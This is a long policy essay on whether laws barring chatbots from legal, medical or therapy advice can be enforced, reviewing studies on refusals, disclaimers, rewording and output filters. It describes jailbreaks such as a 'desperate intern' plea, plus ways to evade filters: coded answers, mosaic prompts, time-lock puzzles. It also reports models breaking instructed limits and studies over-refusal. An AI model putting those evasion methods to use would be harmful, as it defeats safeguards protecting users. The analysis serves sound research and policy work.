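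The last answer would be general information on its own, but what came before it makes it advice. A rule applied to each reply separately could therefore allow the whole conversation, while a rule applied to the conversation as a whole has to specify when the assistant should have stopped, and the tests don't identify that point. The patient can move from information to advice in the same way, by asking about the dose for adults, then for people over 65, then for people with kidney disease.

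Experiments by Escher and colleagues give some idea of how models behave as users reveal more. They ran three-turn conversations about legal problems with 23 models. Half of the conversations included the user's location. Stating the location raised the share of replies containing legal advice in 21 of the models, by a median of 4.4 percentage points. Between the first and second replies, the rate at which models suggested seeing a lawyer or a legal-aid organization fell in 22 of the 23 models, by a median of 12.6 points. The second request differed from the first, so some of that fall may come from the kind of request rather than the length of the conversation.

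A careful adviser asks for missing facts, but doing so can turn information into professional advice. The lawyers who reviewed transcripts for Escher and colleagues complained that chatbots asked too few questions. One personal-injury lawyer noted that they did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although lay people tend to "just focus on broken bones". Yet collecting a person's facts and applying the law to them is work that the law reserves for lawyers. A company that wanted its chatbot to give only information could train it to ask fewer questions, but people who used it anyway would get worse answers.

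### How far lawyers agree on the line

In August 2023, Cheong and colleagues held seven online workshops on where legal information ends and advice begins. The 20 participants were legal experts, including practising attorneys, law teachers and law students, nearly all in the United States. The researchers had collected 33 realistic questions from a Reddit forum on legal advice and from legal practice. Each participant saw 20 questions, picked two to four, and chose among seven ways for a chatbot to respond, ranging from a content warning or a refusal to recommending what the user should do. The participants then discussed their choices. OpenAI funded the work through a grant programme.

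Most of the experts' choices fell in the middle of the range. Nobody chose a bare content warning, few wanted the chatbot to recommend actions, and most thought it appropriate to provide factual legal information. Experts who used AI more were more open to tailored answers. But the experts reached limited consensus on how a chatbot should respond, and they mostly debated the difference between information and opinion.

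The participants offered rules of thumb. A chatbot can explain that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but should not judge whether someone who fell asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking has committed the offence. It should not recommend steps, predict who will win or weigh costs against benefits. Cheong and colleagues match this to a method law students learn: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts and reach a conclusion. The first two steps are information and the last two are opinion. Follow-up questions complicated this distinction here too. Many participants liked the idea of a chatbot that helps people refine their questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting, but one replied, "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

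The workshops were designed to bring out considerations and did not measure agreement. Participants chose their own cases, so there is no figure for how often two lawyers would classify the same answer the same way.

Escher and colleagues have such a figure, from November 2026. They started from 65 court cases on unauthorized practice, covering immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each case, they described the client's situation in the first person and added three requests for the kind of help the court had found unlawful. They also wrote a marking guide for each request, based on the judge's reasoning. In an Ohio foreclosure case, for instance, a reply that explains the process and the usual options counts as information, while one that names the documents this user should file counts as advice.

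Two of the researchers then independently labelled 102 chatbot replies and disagreed on 11 of them. Their score on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.78. That is good agreement and some evidence that the line can be drawn consistently, but the test was very favourable. The two raters had written the requests and the marking guides themselves, and had discussed their disagreements on an earlier set of replies. The requests were also based on conduct that courts had already condemned, so they are weak evidence about borderline cases. A language model given the same guides agreed less well with the two raters, with kappas of 0.62 and 0.59.

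The guides also include choices that another state might not make. Under the guide for the Ohio case, a chatbot gives legal advice if it supplies any template for a court document. Missouri's Supreme Court has allowed companies to sell blank divorce forms with instructions, as long as they give no personal advice. So the agreement is on how to apply a detailed guide to a particular question, and somebody has to write that guide first. Having practising lawyers classify ordinary chatbot conversations without a guide would test the premise better, and I expect they would agree less.

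### Peer support and religious counselling

Illinois exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials from its ban on unlicensed therapy. A priest, a volunteer who has recovered from panic disorder, a self-help book and a psychologist might all teach the same breathing exercise and offer much the same reassurance. Only the psychologist needs a licence, so whether someone has provided therapy depends on more than the words used.

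The Act defines peer support as the work of "individuals with lived experience" of mental illness or of recovery from substance use, who offer encouragement, understanding and guidance "without clinical intervention". The blog post *An Illinois AI therapy ban* cannot say what that last phrase means, or where therapy ends and self-help begins. Its example is 7 Cups, a website that matches trained volunteers with people who want support. The volunteers do not seem to intervene clinically, but some people may turn to them instead of a therapist who would.

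Chatbots fit these exemptions badly. A chatbot has no lived experience of panic attacks, so it can hardly be a peer, even if its messages closely resemble a volunteer's. The same blog post concludes that chatbots for spiritual support remain legal in Illinois. That conclusion may be hasty, because the Act describes religious counselling as provided by clergy and other religious leaders as part of their religious duties. A church that offered a chatbot under its pastor's direction would have a better argument for the exemption than a software company selling an AI priest.

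The exemptions fit awkwardly into a rule about outputs because they depend on who is speaking and in what role, and the text of an AI system's answer shows neither. Legislators could drop the exemptions for AI and forbid chatbots to give any support that resembles therapy, but chatbots would then have to withhold comfort that any neighbour may lawfully offer. Illinois avoided this problem by regulating the offer of a service.

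### Whether a vague line is good enough

Oliver Roberts argues in the Bloomberg Government article that New York's original bill would have left courts to guess where lawful information ends. He points to the missing definitions and to the word "permit". The bill leaves unclear whether a company permits an answer whenever it fails to prevent it, when it is careless about safeguards, or only when it knows about the answer.

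Part of this criticism goes too far. The bill restricted only responses that would be unauthorized practice if a person gave them. Anyone may tell a tenant the state's notice period, so the ban would not cover it, although the word "information" would if read alone. CLEAR's *New York bill on AI and unauthorized practice of a profession* interprets the bill narrowly too, as a ban on responses that amount to professional services. The objection to "permit" is harder to answer, since licensing law has had little need to cover what a company must do about answers it never saw.

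Defenders of the bill can reply that licensing law has always had vague boundaries. LegalZoom argued that applying Missouri's statute to its questionnaire would violate due process, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri rejected the argument. A statute is void for vagueness only if it fails to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it forbids, and earlier decisions had given the company that notice. Missouri's Supreme Court had said that legal practice was impossible to define exhaustively, but it continued to decide cases. Private lawsuits are not new either, since Missouri lets customers sue for three times what they paid.

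People without law degrees also distinguish information from advice every day. Texas gives its court staff a list of examples, which Cheong and colleagues reproduce. A clerk may explain how to file a small claims action but not whether it would be better than an ordinary civil action, and what a "certificate of service" is but not whether someone divorcing should list a gift their parents gave them last month as separate property.

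The reply succeeds as a point about constitutional law, at least in Missouri, and it shows that the first premise is too strong as stated, because courts and clerks can recognise clear cases. It is less useful to a company that has to apply the line between information and advice in advance. Missouri's courts drew that line over half a century, in separate disputes about estate agents, divorce kits, escrow companies, living trusts and banks, each with a full record of what had happened. When an unsure clerk declines to answer and sends someone to a lawyer, only that visitor is affected, but a chatbot company that adopts the same practice applies it to every user, including those who only wanted to know the notice period.

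A legislature could reduce the uncertainty by naming the clear cases, for example by forbidding chatbots to draft court papers or choose a prescription drug for a particular person. Companies would find such a rule much easier to follow, but it would not cover the tenant's gradual conversation or the nightly talks about panic, where a user may rely on the answers just as heavily.

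## Whether rewording a request defeats a restriction

Even if a legislature named the clear cases, such as court papers and prescription drugs, companies might be unable to enforce the rule. The second premise is that they cannot, because a user who rewords the request gets essentially the same advice. Examples of chatbots giving advice they arguably should have withheld come from three quite different situations, and do not necessarily support this premise.

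An assistant restricted from giving legal advice sometimes gives it without anyone trying to evade the restriction. For example, a tenant pastes in an eviction notice, asks whether it is valid and gets an assessment. Sometimes the assistant declines, and the tenant tries again in good faith by asking about a friend or by splitting the question into smaller ones. Sometimes a user who knows about the restriction writes a jailbreak to get past it.

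Only good-faith rewording bears directly on the premise. When an assistant answers a plain request, its developer most likely never tried to stop it from doing so. Deliberate jailbreaks do work, as Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) note of medical safeguards in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. But what a determined person can do may be a poor guide to what most tenants and patients will do.

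### An instruction to stay within device rules

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) is the best-known experiment on medical advice. It included a jailbreak, but its findings are mostly about plain requests. The researchers tested the May and October 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorized it as a medical device. It could therefore offer recommendations to a health professional but could not replace or direct the professional's judgment. They warned that giving a specific directive on diagnosis or treatment would break this rule, especially in an emergency. They called such directives "device-like" because, under FDA guidance, they can make software a medical device.

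The researchers then asked each model for advice on preventive care, for help with an emergency, and for help again using a scripted plea they called the "desperate intern" jailbreak, always in that order. The five scenarios came from cardiology (cardiac arrest), family medicine (sepsis), immunology (anaphylaxis), neurology (stroke) and psychiatry (opioid overdose). Each model went through every scenario five times, so each percentage for a model is based on 25 replies. The researchers then repeated the whole procedure with longer instructions containing 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance.

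| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short instructions | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" jailbreak | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

*Share of final replies that were device-like, from Weissman and colleagues.*

The jailbreak did little to increase violations. GPT-4 had already broken the rule every time someone described an emergency, and it did so less often after the plea. Llama-3 broke the rule more often after the plea in only one of the two conditions. Weissman and colleagues concluded that a jailbreak was unnecessary in most cases. A jailbreak can also be hard to distinguish from a rewording, since a junior doctor who really was overwhelmed could send the same plea.

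In four of the preventive-care runs with short instructions, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with an apology. This looks like the effect of an output filter, but if so, the filter let through about half of the emergency advice.

The 48 examples made no difference to the overall rate in emergencies. However, an earlier version of the paper, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), covered only the short instructions and the May versions of the models. The researchers probably tested the long instructions on the October versions, in which case any difference between the two conditions could come from the update.

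It is also doubtful that the models should have obeyed. Some of the advice, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, suited only trained staff, but much of it, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose, was what any bystander should do. The researchers judged all of it clinically appropriate, which seems inconsistent with their own examples, in which Llama-3 suggests aspirin for anaphylaxis, a stroke and an overdose. Aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding.

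The experiment tested two models from 2024 that are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated it on models from 2025 or 2026. It showed that written instructions, the easiest tool for a deployer to use, did not stop the models from breaking a rule about content. It did not test how well a developer could enforce such a rule by training a model to refuse.

### How often assistants refuse

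Newer studies test assistants that have not been told to hold back. Outright refusals of health questions have become rare. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) put 610 conversations about mental health to 20 models, and 18 of them refused none. Claude Opus 5 returned an empty refusal in 10 conversations (1.6%) and Claude Fable 5 in three (0.5%). Opus 5's refusals were concentrated in questions about psychiatric medication and requests that appeared to come from clinicians asking about their patients. Clinicians are the users best able to judge an answer, so the few remaining refusals do not seem to be the ones a licensing board would want.

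*HealMed* (2026) gives similar figures for medicine in general, from 3,600 answers per model in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of open-ended questions, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. None of the four models tested refused a question in English, but GPT-4o refused 2% of questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. A Zulu speaker could therefore get past a refusal by asking again in English, without suspecting that the language mattered.

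Escher and colleagues classified 58.4% of nearly 27,000 replies as legal advice. The rate ranged from 20.3% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models gave significantly more advice than older ones. All the requests came from court cases on unauthorized practice, so the rate in ordinary conversations could be quite different. The other 41.6% of replies counted as lawful and included both refusals and replies that gave only general information.

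These numbers do not prove that restrictions fail, because no statute told the developers to make their models refuse, and several developers have said that they want fewer refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which examined how models respond to harmful requests, better indicates what developers can do when they try. Models declined 95% of the requests about violent crimes and 92% of those about sex-related crimes, but only 47% of those for specialized advice.

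That gap must partly reflect effort, since developers care more about violent crime than about bad tax advice. It probably also reflects difficulty, because a request for help with a violent crime is usually easy to recognize, while a harmful request for legal or medical advice may differ from a harmless one by a single fact. A developer that raised the rate for advice to 95% would probably block a lot of advice that the law allows.

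### Disclaimers and referrals

Models can also answer and add a warning. Sharma and colleagues tracked explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional and cannot replace one. They asked every model 500 health questions that people commonly type into search engines, repeating each question three times. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none. The 2022 figure is less reliable because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the later decline covers models from several companies.

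GPT-3.5 Turbo added a warning to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can poison someone.

A suggestion to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer in that study, and such suggestions remain common. For *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. A language model classified 85% of the answers as recommending a professional and 11% as including a disclaimer. People who checked a sample were stricter and found the recommendation in 74%. Twenty-one of the models gave a disclaimer in under 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave one in about nine out of ten.

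The two studies used different questions and different sets of models, so the 11% does not show that disclaimers have become more common again since 2025. GPT-3.5 Turbo was in both, and its disclaimer rate on mental health questions was 80.7% in the older study but at most 24% in the newer one, depending on who seemed to be asking. The measured rate evidently depends heavily on how researchers ask questions and count disclaimers, so the downward trend within one study is better evidence than any comparison between the two.

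Referrals mostly accompany the advice rather than replace it. Each answer that Flathers and colleagues collected in *Curbside Chatbots* mentioned about 14 treatments or other resources. In the legal test by Escher and colleagues, 81% of replies suggested a lawyer or a legal-aid organization and 58.4% gave legal advice, so at least 39% did both. The advice in such a reply gives a tenant a reason not to follow the referral.

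### Rewording in good faith

None of this shows what happens when an assistant holds something back and an ordinary user asks again. *Curbside Chatbots* comes closest, because the researchers wrote each case three ways, as a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative and a patient describing themselves. They also varied the question, asking in one version what the model would recommend and in others about a particular kind of treatment, such as medication.

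One of the cases was binge-eating disorder, for which the FDA has approved a single drug, lisdexamfetamine. When asked the open question, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When asked whether there were any medications to recommend, they recommended it in 91%, 83% and 79% of answers, respectively.

So a patient would probably hear about the drug if they asked about medication, but not if they asked what to do. They could ask about medication without trying to trick the model or knowing that anything was missing. Nobody had forbidden the models to name the drug, so this doesn't show a restriction failing. But a company that complied with an output restriction by steering its model away from drug names would have to make sure the model still avoided them when asked a follow-up question that almost any patient might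 ask.

Some details did depend on who seemed to be asking. Models gave a dose in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug to clinicians and in 4 of 265 mentions to patients and caregivers. A patient who wrote in the style of a clinical note might therefore get more of these details. The experiment can't show how much more, because the clinicians' version always named the diagnosis, while the other versions often only described symptoms.

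Rewording can also make a model more likely to refuse. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a test of four small models on 1,652 passages from judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. When the researchers added an opening that invoked the supreme court, Llama 3.1's refusal rate on the English passages rose from 18.8% to 69.0%. Two of the other models hardly refused anything with or without the opening. Llama 3.1 would have refused a court clerk who honestly explained the setting more often than one who explained nothing. An assistant that responds to wording in this way will sometimes refuse users a rule is meant to allow and answer those it is meant to stop.

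A long conversation can lead a model to break its limits even when the user has no strategy. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran conversations of up to 20 turns between simulated psychiatric patients and three chatbots, looking for replies that a careful therapist would avoid, such as a promise that the patient will definitely be fine. In one version, the patient followed a fixed script regardless of the chatbot's replies. In the other, the patient looked for weak points in each reply and pressed on them. Both versions produced violations at similar rates, but the first violation came after an average of 9.21 turns with the scripted patient and 4.64 with the probing one.

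That finding overstates what innocent users would encounter, because the researchers wrote even the fixed script to escalate towards the boundary. A person who talks about panic attacks every night might never escalate, but their conversations run to far more than 20 turns.

Users can sometimes get a chatbot to stop recommending outside help just by declining it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) studied 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations that opened with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. In 99.7% of the conversations, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help. The scripted user then declined, up to ten times. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending help after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Gemini 3.7 Flash continued almost to the end, while Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always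 stopped after the first refusal. In all five product lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A chatbot that does so once and then drops the subject may well satisfy such a rule, and it is not obvious that it should keep repeating the referral. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked whether the user was safe once the conversation had moved to another topic, while the Claude models kept asking about safety after they had stopped recommending outside help. A regulator enforcing an output restriction might well check only first replies, which can miss differences like these.

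Together, the experiments support a modest version of the second premise. Current assistants usually give the substance of the advice to anyone who asks plainly, and when they withhold something, an ordinary follow-up question often gets it. No one has shown that this would also be true of a model whose developer had trained it intensively to withhold legal or medical advice because the law required it.

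### Who gets round the rule

Critics tend to conclude that such restrictions are pointless because users can evade any of them by rewording a request. If that premise is right, the conclusion follows for some dangers. If an assistant must not explain how to make a biological weapon, the person who evades the rule is an attacker, other people suffer the harm, and one success in a million attempts may be a catastrophe, so stopping most attempts is not enough.

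Advice is different because the person who gets round the rule is usually the person it protects. If the tenant extracts a bad assessment of the notice, the tenant loses the apartment. The harm also accumulates one user at a time. If 100 tenants would lose their homes through bad advice and a restriction prevents 60 of those losses, it has done a great deal of good, even though the other 40 tenants got round it. Legislators should therefore judge such a rule by how much harm it prevents on average, and the worst case that a determined user can produce is poor evidence of that.

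There are exceptions. A parent may get the system to state a dose for a child, and the tenant's friend may be real and act on what the tenant passes along.

The law already treats users and companies differently. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* notes that the Illinois law does not penalize people who seek answers from AI, and New York's original bill would not have done so either. A user who gets around a restriction has therefore not shown that the law is ineffective, because the regulator can still examine what the company offered by default and how easily its chatbot could be talked past the restriction.

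A user who writes a jailbreak can be said to have accepted the risk, because they deliberately evaded a warning and at least know that somebody thought the answer unsafe. That reasoning doesn't apply to a tenant who pretends out of embarrassment to be asking about a friend, or to a patient who never noticed that the assistant had left something out.

People who keep rewording a refused request may be the ones in most danger. Nepal and colleagues cite research finding that people with severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help from others. If those users also push hardest against a chatbot's limits, a restriction could stop mildly curious users but not the people it was written to protect. Average results across all users would then overstate how well the restriction works for those most at risk.

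### What a default can change

The effect of a default refusal depends on how many people try again. Let *q* be the share of users whom the assistant refuses at first, *r* the share of refused users who reword their request, and *s* the share of those who then succeed. The share of users who get the advice is (1 − *q*) + *q* × *r* × *s*.

How many people a restriction keeps from getting advice depends on how many reword their requests, as well as on how often rewording works. Suppose an assistant refuses 800 of 1,000 tenants who ask about their own notices, and rewording works for nine in ten who try it. If a quarter of the refused tenants reword, 180 get the advice that way, bringing the total to 380 and leaving 620 without it. If nine in ten reword, the total rises to 848, leaving 152 without it.

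The experiments described above give some evidence about *q* and a little about *s*, but none about *r*, because scripts and simulated patients did the asking. Researchers tell simulated patients to ask again, but a real patient may give up, phone a clinic or open a different app.

There is some evidence that a supplier's choice of default changes what users receive. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a written set of principles called a constitution. Escher and colleagues report that the 2023 version included an instruction to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer. Anthropic removed that instruction in January 2026. Given identical requests, Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, gave legal advice at a rate 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and its rate was higher in 60 of the 65 cases. The comparison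 is only suggestive, because Fable 5 was Anthropic's top paid model, Haiku 4.5 was the default for free users, and the two differ in many ways besides the constitution.

Most patients who asked the open question did not learn of lisdexamfetamine, the only approved drug for their condition, while most of those who already knew enough to ask about medication did. A cautious default withholds the most information from the people who know least, whether that information would have helped or hurt them.

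Companies can get better evidence from their own records by counting how many users obtain an assessment of a legal notice after an assistant declines to give one, either within the next few messages or in a new conversation the same day. These counts would supply the missing *r* and *s* for one product. They would not include people who went to another company's chatbot, so researchers would also have to ask a sample of refused users what they did next.

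Even a large fall in the number of people who get advice would not prove that anyone was better off. Eviction cases would make a good test, because court records show whether a tenant replied in time and who won. A company could randomly give some tenants a chatbot's assessment of their eviction notice and others only general information and the number of a legal-aid office, and researchers could compare the court outcomes. If most of the second group soon got the assessment anyway by rewording their requests, the critics would be right that rewording defeats the restriction. If they did not get it and more of them missed the deadline, the restriction would have blocked the assessment but harmed the tenants it was meant to protect. Supporters would need evidence that tenants in the second group went without the assessment and kept their homes more often than those in the first.

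## What output filters can and cannot enforce

A company with a legal duty to withhold advice would do more than give its model instructions, because instructions failed in the experiment by Weissman and colleagues. It could also train the model to refuse and add an output filter. Computer scientists have proved that some filtering tasks are impossible, while Anthropic has built filters that stop nearly all attempts to get help with chemical weapons. Neither result applies directly to legal or medical advice.

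### How a filter decides

Refusal training changes the model itself. The developer collects requests the model should decline and adjusts the model until a refusal is the most likely reply to similar text. The same parameters then produce both refusals and answers, and rewording a request can make a refusal more or less likely.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic builds a separate filter:

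1. Staff write a list of permitted and forbidden categories in ordinary language. The permitted list for chemical weapons includes naming common medicines and explaining high-school chemistry.
2. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category.
3. Software translates, paraphrases and disguises the examples, so that the filter learns to recognize the same substance in different words.
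4. The developer trains another language model on the labelled examples. In use, one filter scores the request. A second scores the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each word or part of a word whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there.

The third step defends directly against rewording. Lowering the threshold in the fourth step catches more forbidden answers but also blocks more allowed ones, so where to set it is a choice. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are probably harmless.

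Refusal training and filters both work from text, which can include more than the latest message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, its filters also check files, search results and the assistant's memory, so they would cover an eviction notice that a tenant uploads. But the text does not establish whether the user has a licence, why they want the answer or what they will do with it. Anyone can type "I am a nurse". Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty with hacking techniques that security professionals use every day, writing that the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. It expects to block such requests until it can limit access to people it has reason to trust. A company that checks a user's profession outside the conversation is applying a context rule.

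### What the impossibility results prove

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge a text by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible computer program, whether its behaviour is forbidden. They concede that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so does not strictly apply to real computers. It also applies to programs, not to ordinary text such as a paragraph about ibuprofen.

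Their next argument covers texts of limited length. A user can ask the model to write its answer in a code that the user can reverse. The coded answer gives this user the same information as the plain one, so a filter that blocks the plain version must also block the coded version. But for any forbidden text and any harmless text, some code turns the first into the second. A filter that checks only the answer, without information about which codes the user can reverse, can't rule out that a harmless-looking paragraph encodes a forbidden one, so it would have to block every answer to be certain of catching all forbidden content.

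The proof is sound, but it assumes a model that can apply the code, a user who can reverse it, a filter that reads only answers, and a rule that tolerates no misses. The first assumption is safer now than in 2023, since models follow complicated instructions better and many can run code. But disguise still makes a model's answers worse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

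The proof assumes a filter that reads only answers, which is no longer true of the best filters. Anthropic's newer ones read each answer together with the request, so they can see an instruction to use a code. Glukhov and colleagues say that their proof does not cover filters on requests, although they think those filters have their own problems when a request contains a program. In any case, a tenant who asks about a friend's notice is not using a code. The proof concerns people who try to deceive a filter, and shows only that some of them could succeed.

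Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects permitted pieces in separate conversations and combines them into something forbidden. Their example is a malicious program whose individual functions are harmless. A filter that examines one conversation at a time cannot prevent this. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, but might be able to learn that from the model too.

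The tenant could do the same by asking in one conversation whether a notice sent by email counts, and in another what happens if a landlord overstates the debt. This matters less for advice than for weapons, because a rule on weapons fails if the user ends up with the knowledge, wherever the pieces came from, whereas licensing law reserves the service of applying the law to somebody's facts for licensed professionals. A tenant who reads general answers and applies them alone is acting lawfully, as people who represent themselves may, even if they do it badly.

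Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat the problem as one of computer security, by controlling access and monitoring users. Both measures depend on who is using the system, so they resemble context rules more than output restrictions.

In a later paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that a filter with less computing power than the model it guards can miss harmful requests. They point out that a filter on requests has to use less computation than the model, since otherwise the company could use the filter as its model. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a message that someone can seal quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open. If an attacker seals a harmful request inside an innocent-looking one, the model has time to open it but the filter does not, so the filter cannot tell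 the request from an ordinary one.

Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. The result applies only where harm is hard to recognize from the answer; otherwise, they note, such a filter is trivial to build.

These theorems show that there are models that no outside filter can guard. Ball and colleagues construct such models for the proof and call the models' behaviour contrived. They do not prove that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. The best-known time-lock puzzle also relies on an unproved assumption, that a long chain of multiplications with very large numbers has no shortcut. A shortcut would break that puzzle but would not make any filter better at recognizing medical advice.

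The assumption that the filter sits outside the model has weakened since the paper appeared. The latest system from Cunningham and colleagues includes a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity while the model writes. Ball and colleagues limit their conclusion to filters without access to the model's internals, so their theorems neither rule out a system of this kind nor show that it works.

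The theory therefore implies that no filter can be guaranteed to stop everyone. Legislators who want to protect most tenants and patients need to know how often filters make mistakes.

### A million health questions

Suppose people send an assistant 1,000,000 health questions, of which 5% ask for personal medical advice that the law forbids it to give, and a filter classifies both kinds of question correctly 95% of the time. The filter blocks 47,500 of the 50,000 forbidden questions and misses 2,500. It also blocks 5% of the 950,000 allowed questions, which is another 47,500, so half of the questions it blocks are allowed.

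Let *p* be the share of questions that are forbidden, *h* the share of forbidden questions that the filter blocks, and *f* the share of allowed questions that it blocks. The share of blocks that are mistakes is (1 − *p*)*f* / [(1 − *p*)*f* + *ph*]. The table shows this share for different values of *p*, *h* and *f*.

| Forbidden share (*p*) | Forbidden questions caught (*h*) | Allowed questions blocked (*f*) | Correct blocks | Misses | Wrong blocks | Wrong share of blocks |
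|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 5% | 99% | 5% | 49,500 | 500 | 47,500 | 49% |
| 5% | 95% | 1% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 9,500 | 17% |
| 20% | 95% | 5% | 190,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 950 | 50 | 49,950 | 98% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.05% | 950 | 50 | 500 | 34% |

*Illustrative figures for 1,000,000 questions, rounded.*

Catching 99% of the forbidden questions instead of 95% removes four-fifths of the misses but doesn't reduce the number of people wrongly turned away. That number depends almost entirely on *f*, the share of allowed questions that the filter blocks, because allowed questions are much more common. The rarer the forbidden category, the smaller *f* has to be to keep most blocks correct. If only one question in a thousand is forbidden and *f* is 5%, almost every block is a mistake. If *f* falls to 0.05%, a third of the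 blocks are still mistakes, but they affect only about 500 people in a million.

Even 95% accuracy may be optimistic for advice. The two human raters in the legal test by Escher and colleagues agreed on only 89% of replies, and nobody can show that a filter is right 95% of the time if the people checking it disagree that often.

The calculation also does not account for mistakes being more common on borderline questions, such as whether people with kidney disease can take ibuprofen. A filter is therefore more likely to withhold the warning from the patient who most needs it than to block an answer to someone who asks what ibuprofen is.

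### Why filters do better on weapons

Anthropic's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons come close to the table's last row. The company published results for three versions.

| Version | Resistance to attack | Refusals in ordinary use | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | No attack got all ten forbidden answers in over 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | — |
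| Improved version for chemical weapons, 2025 | Blocked over 95% of automated attacks, against 14% without filters | Up by 0.38 percentage points | 23.7% on top of running the model |
| Production version, 2026 | One serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of traffic | 3.5% of the cost of an earlier filter |

*From Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) and Cunningham and colleagues (2026).*

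The prototype's testers could earn up to $15,000. An attack counted as a success if the answers contained at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give. On a sample of the testers' requests, refusal training alone lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding a filter on requests lowered it to 2%, and also filtering answers lowered it to 0.5%.

The production version saves money by running the probe on all traffic and calling a larger filter only for the roughly 5.5% that the probe flags. In December 2025, Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% by recording what the filter would have blocked without blocking it. Some of those refusals may have been for genuine weapons requests, so the rate of mistakes could be lower.

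Outside testers also found that these defences have improved. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, the second took experts 40 times as much effort to break. The institute has still found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Reports of a successful attack can be hard to assess. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5's defences shortly after its release in June 2026, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak.

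In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who works on these tests, said his team took about five hours to break a model on a narrow set of requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes to break the same model on other harmful categories. He attributed the difference more to deliberate investment by the companies than to models becoming cleverer. A supporter of output restrictions could reasonably argue that companies would invest in filtering medical advice too if the law made them.

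Investment would probably help, but it would not remove every reason that advice is harder to filter. One reason is that rewording a request for advice need not make the answer less useful. Many of the best attacks on the prototype disguised a harmful question as a harmless one, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues believe that this often made the answers much less useful. Someone who wants a weapon needs specific and accurate detail, which a vague question tends to lose. But the tenant who says the notice is a friend's gets the same answer.

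Medical advice also differs from chemical weapons in how many people ask questions near the boundary. Very few chatbot users ask about anything close to nerve agents, so Anthropic can block many harmless chemistry questions and still refuse very little of its total traffic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that wrong blocks rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole. In medicine, the questions near the boundary are ordinary health questions, and a filter with a wide margin would block a large share of them.

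The setting matters less for weapons than for medical advice. Almost nobody should receive instructions for a chemical weapon, so a filter can usually block them without information about the user. But a doctor may need to check a dose that a chatbot is not allowed to recommend to a patient.

Finally, these filters protect only models that a company runs itself. Davies reported much less progress with models that people can download and alter, since they can remove the safeguards. Removing them takes more skill than rewording a question, but once one person has done it, others can use the altered model.

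### Over-refusal in medicine and law

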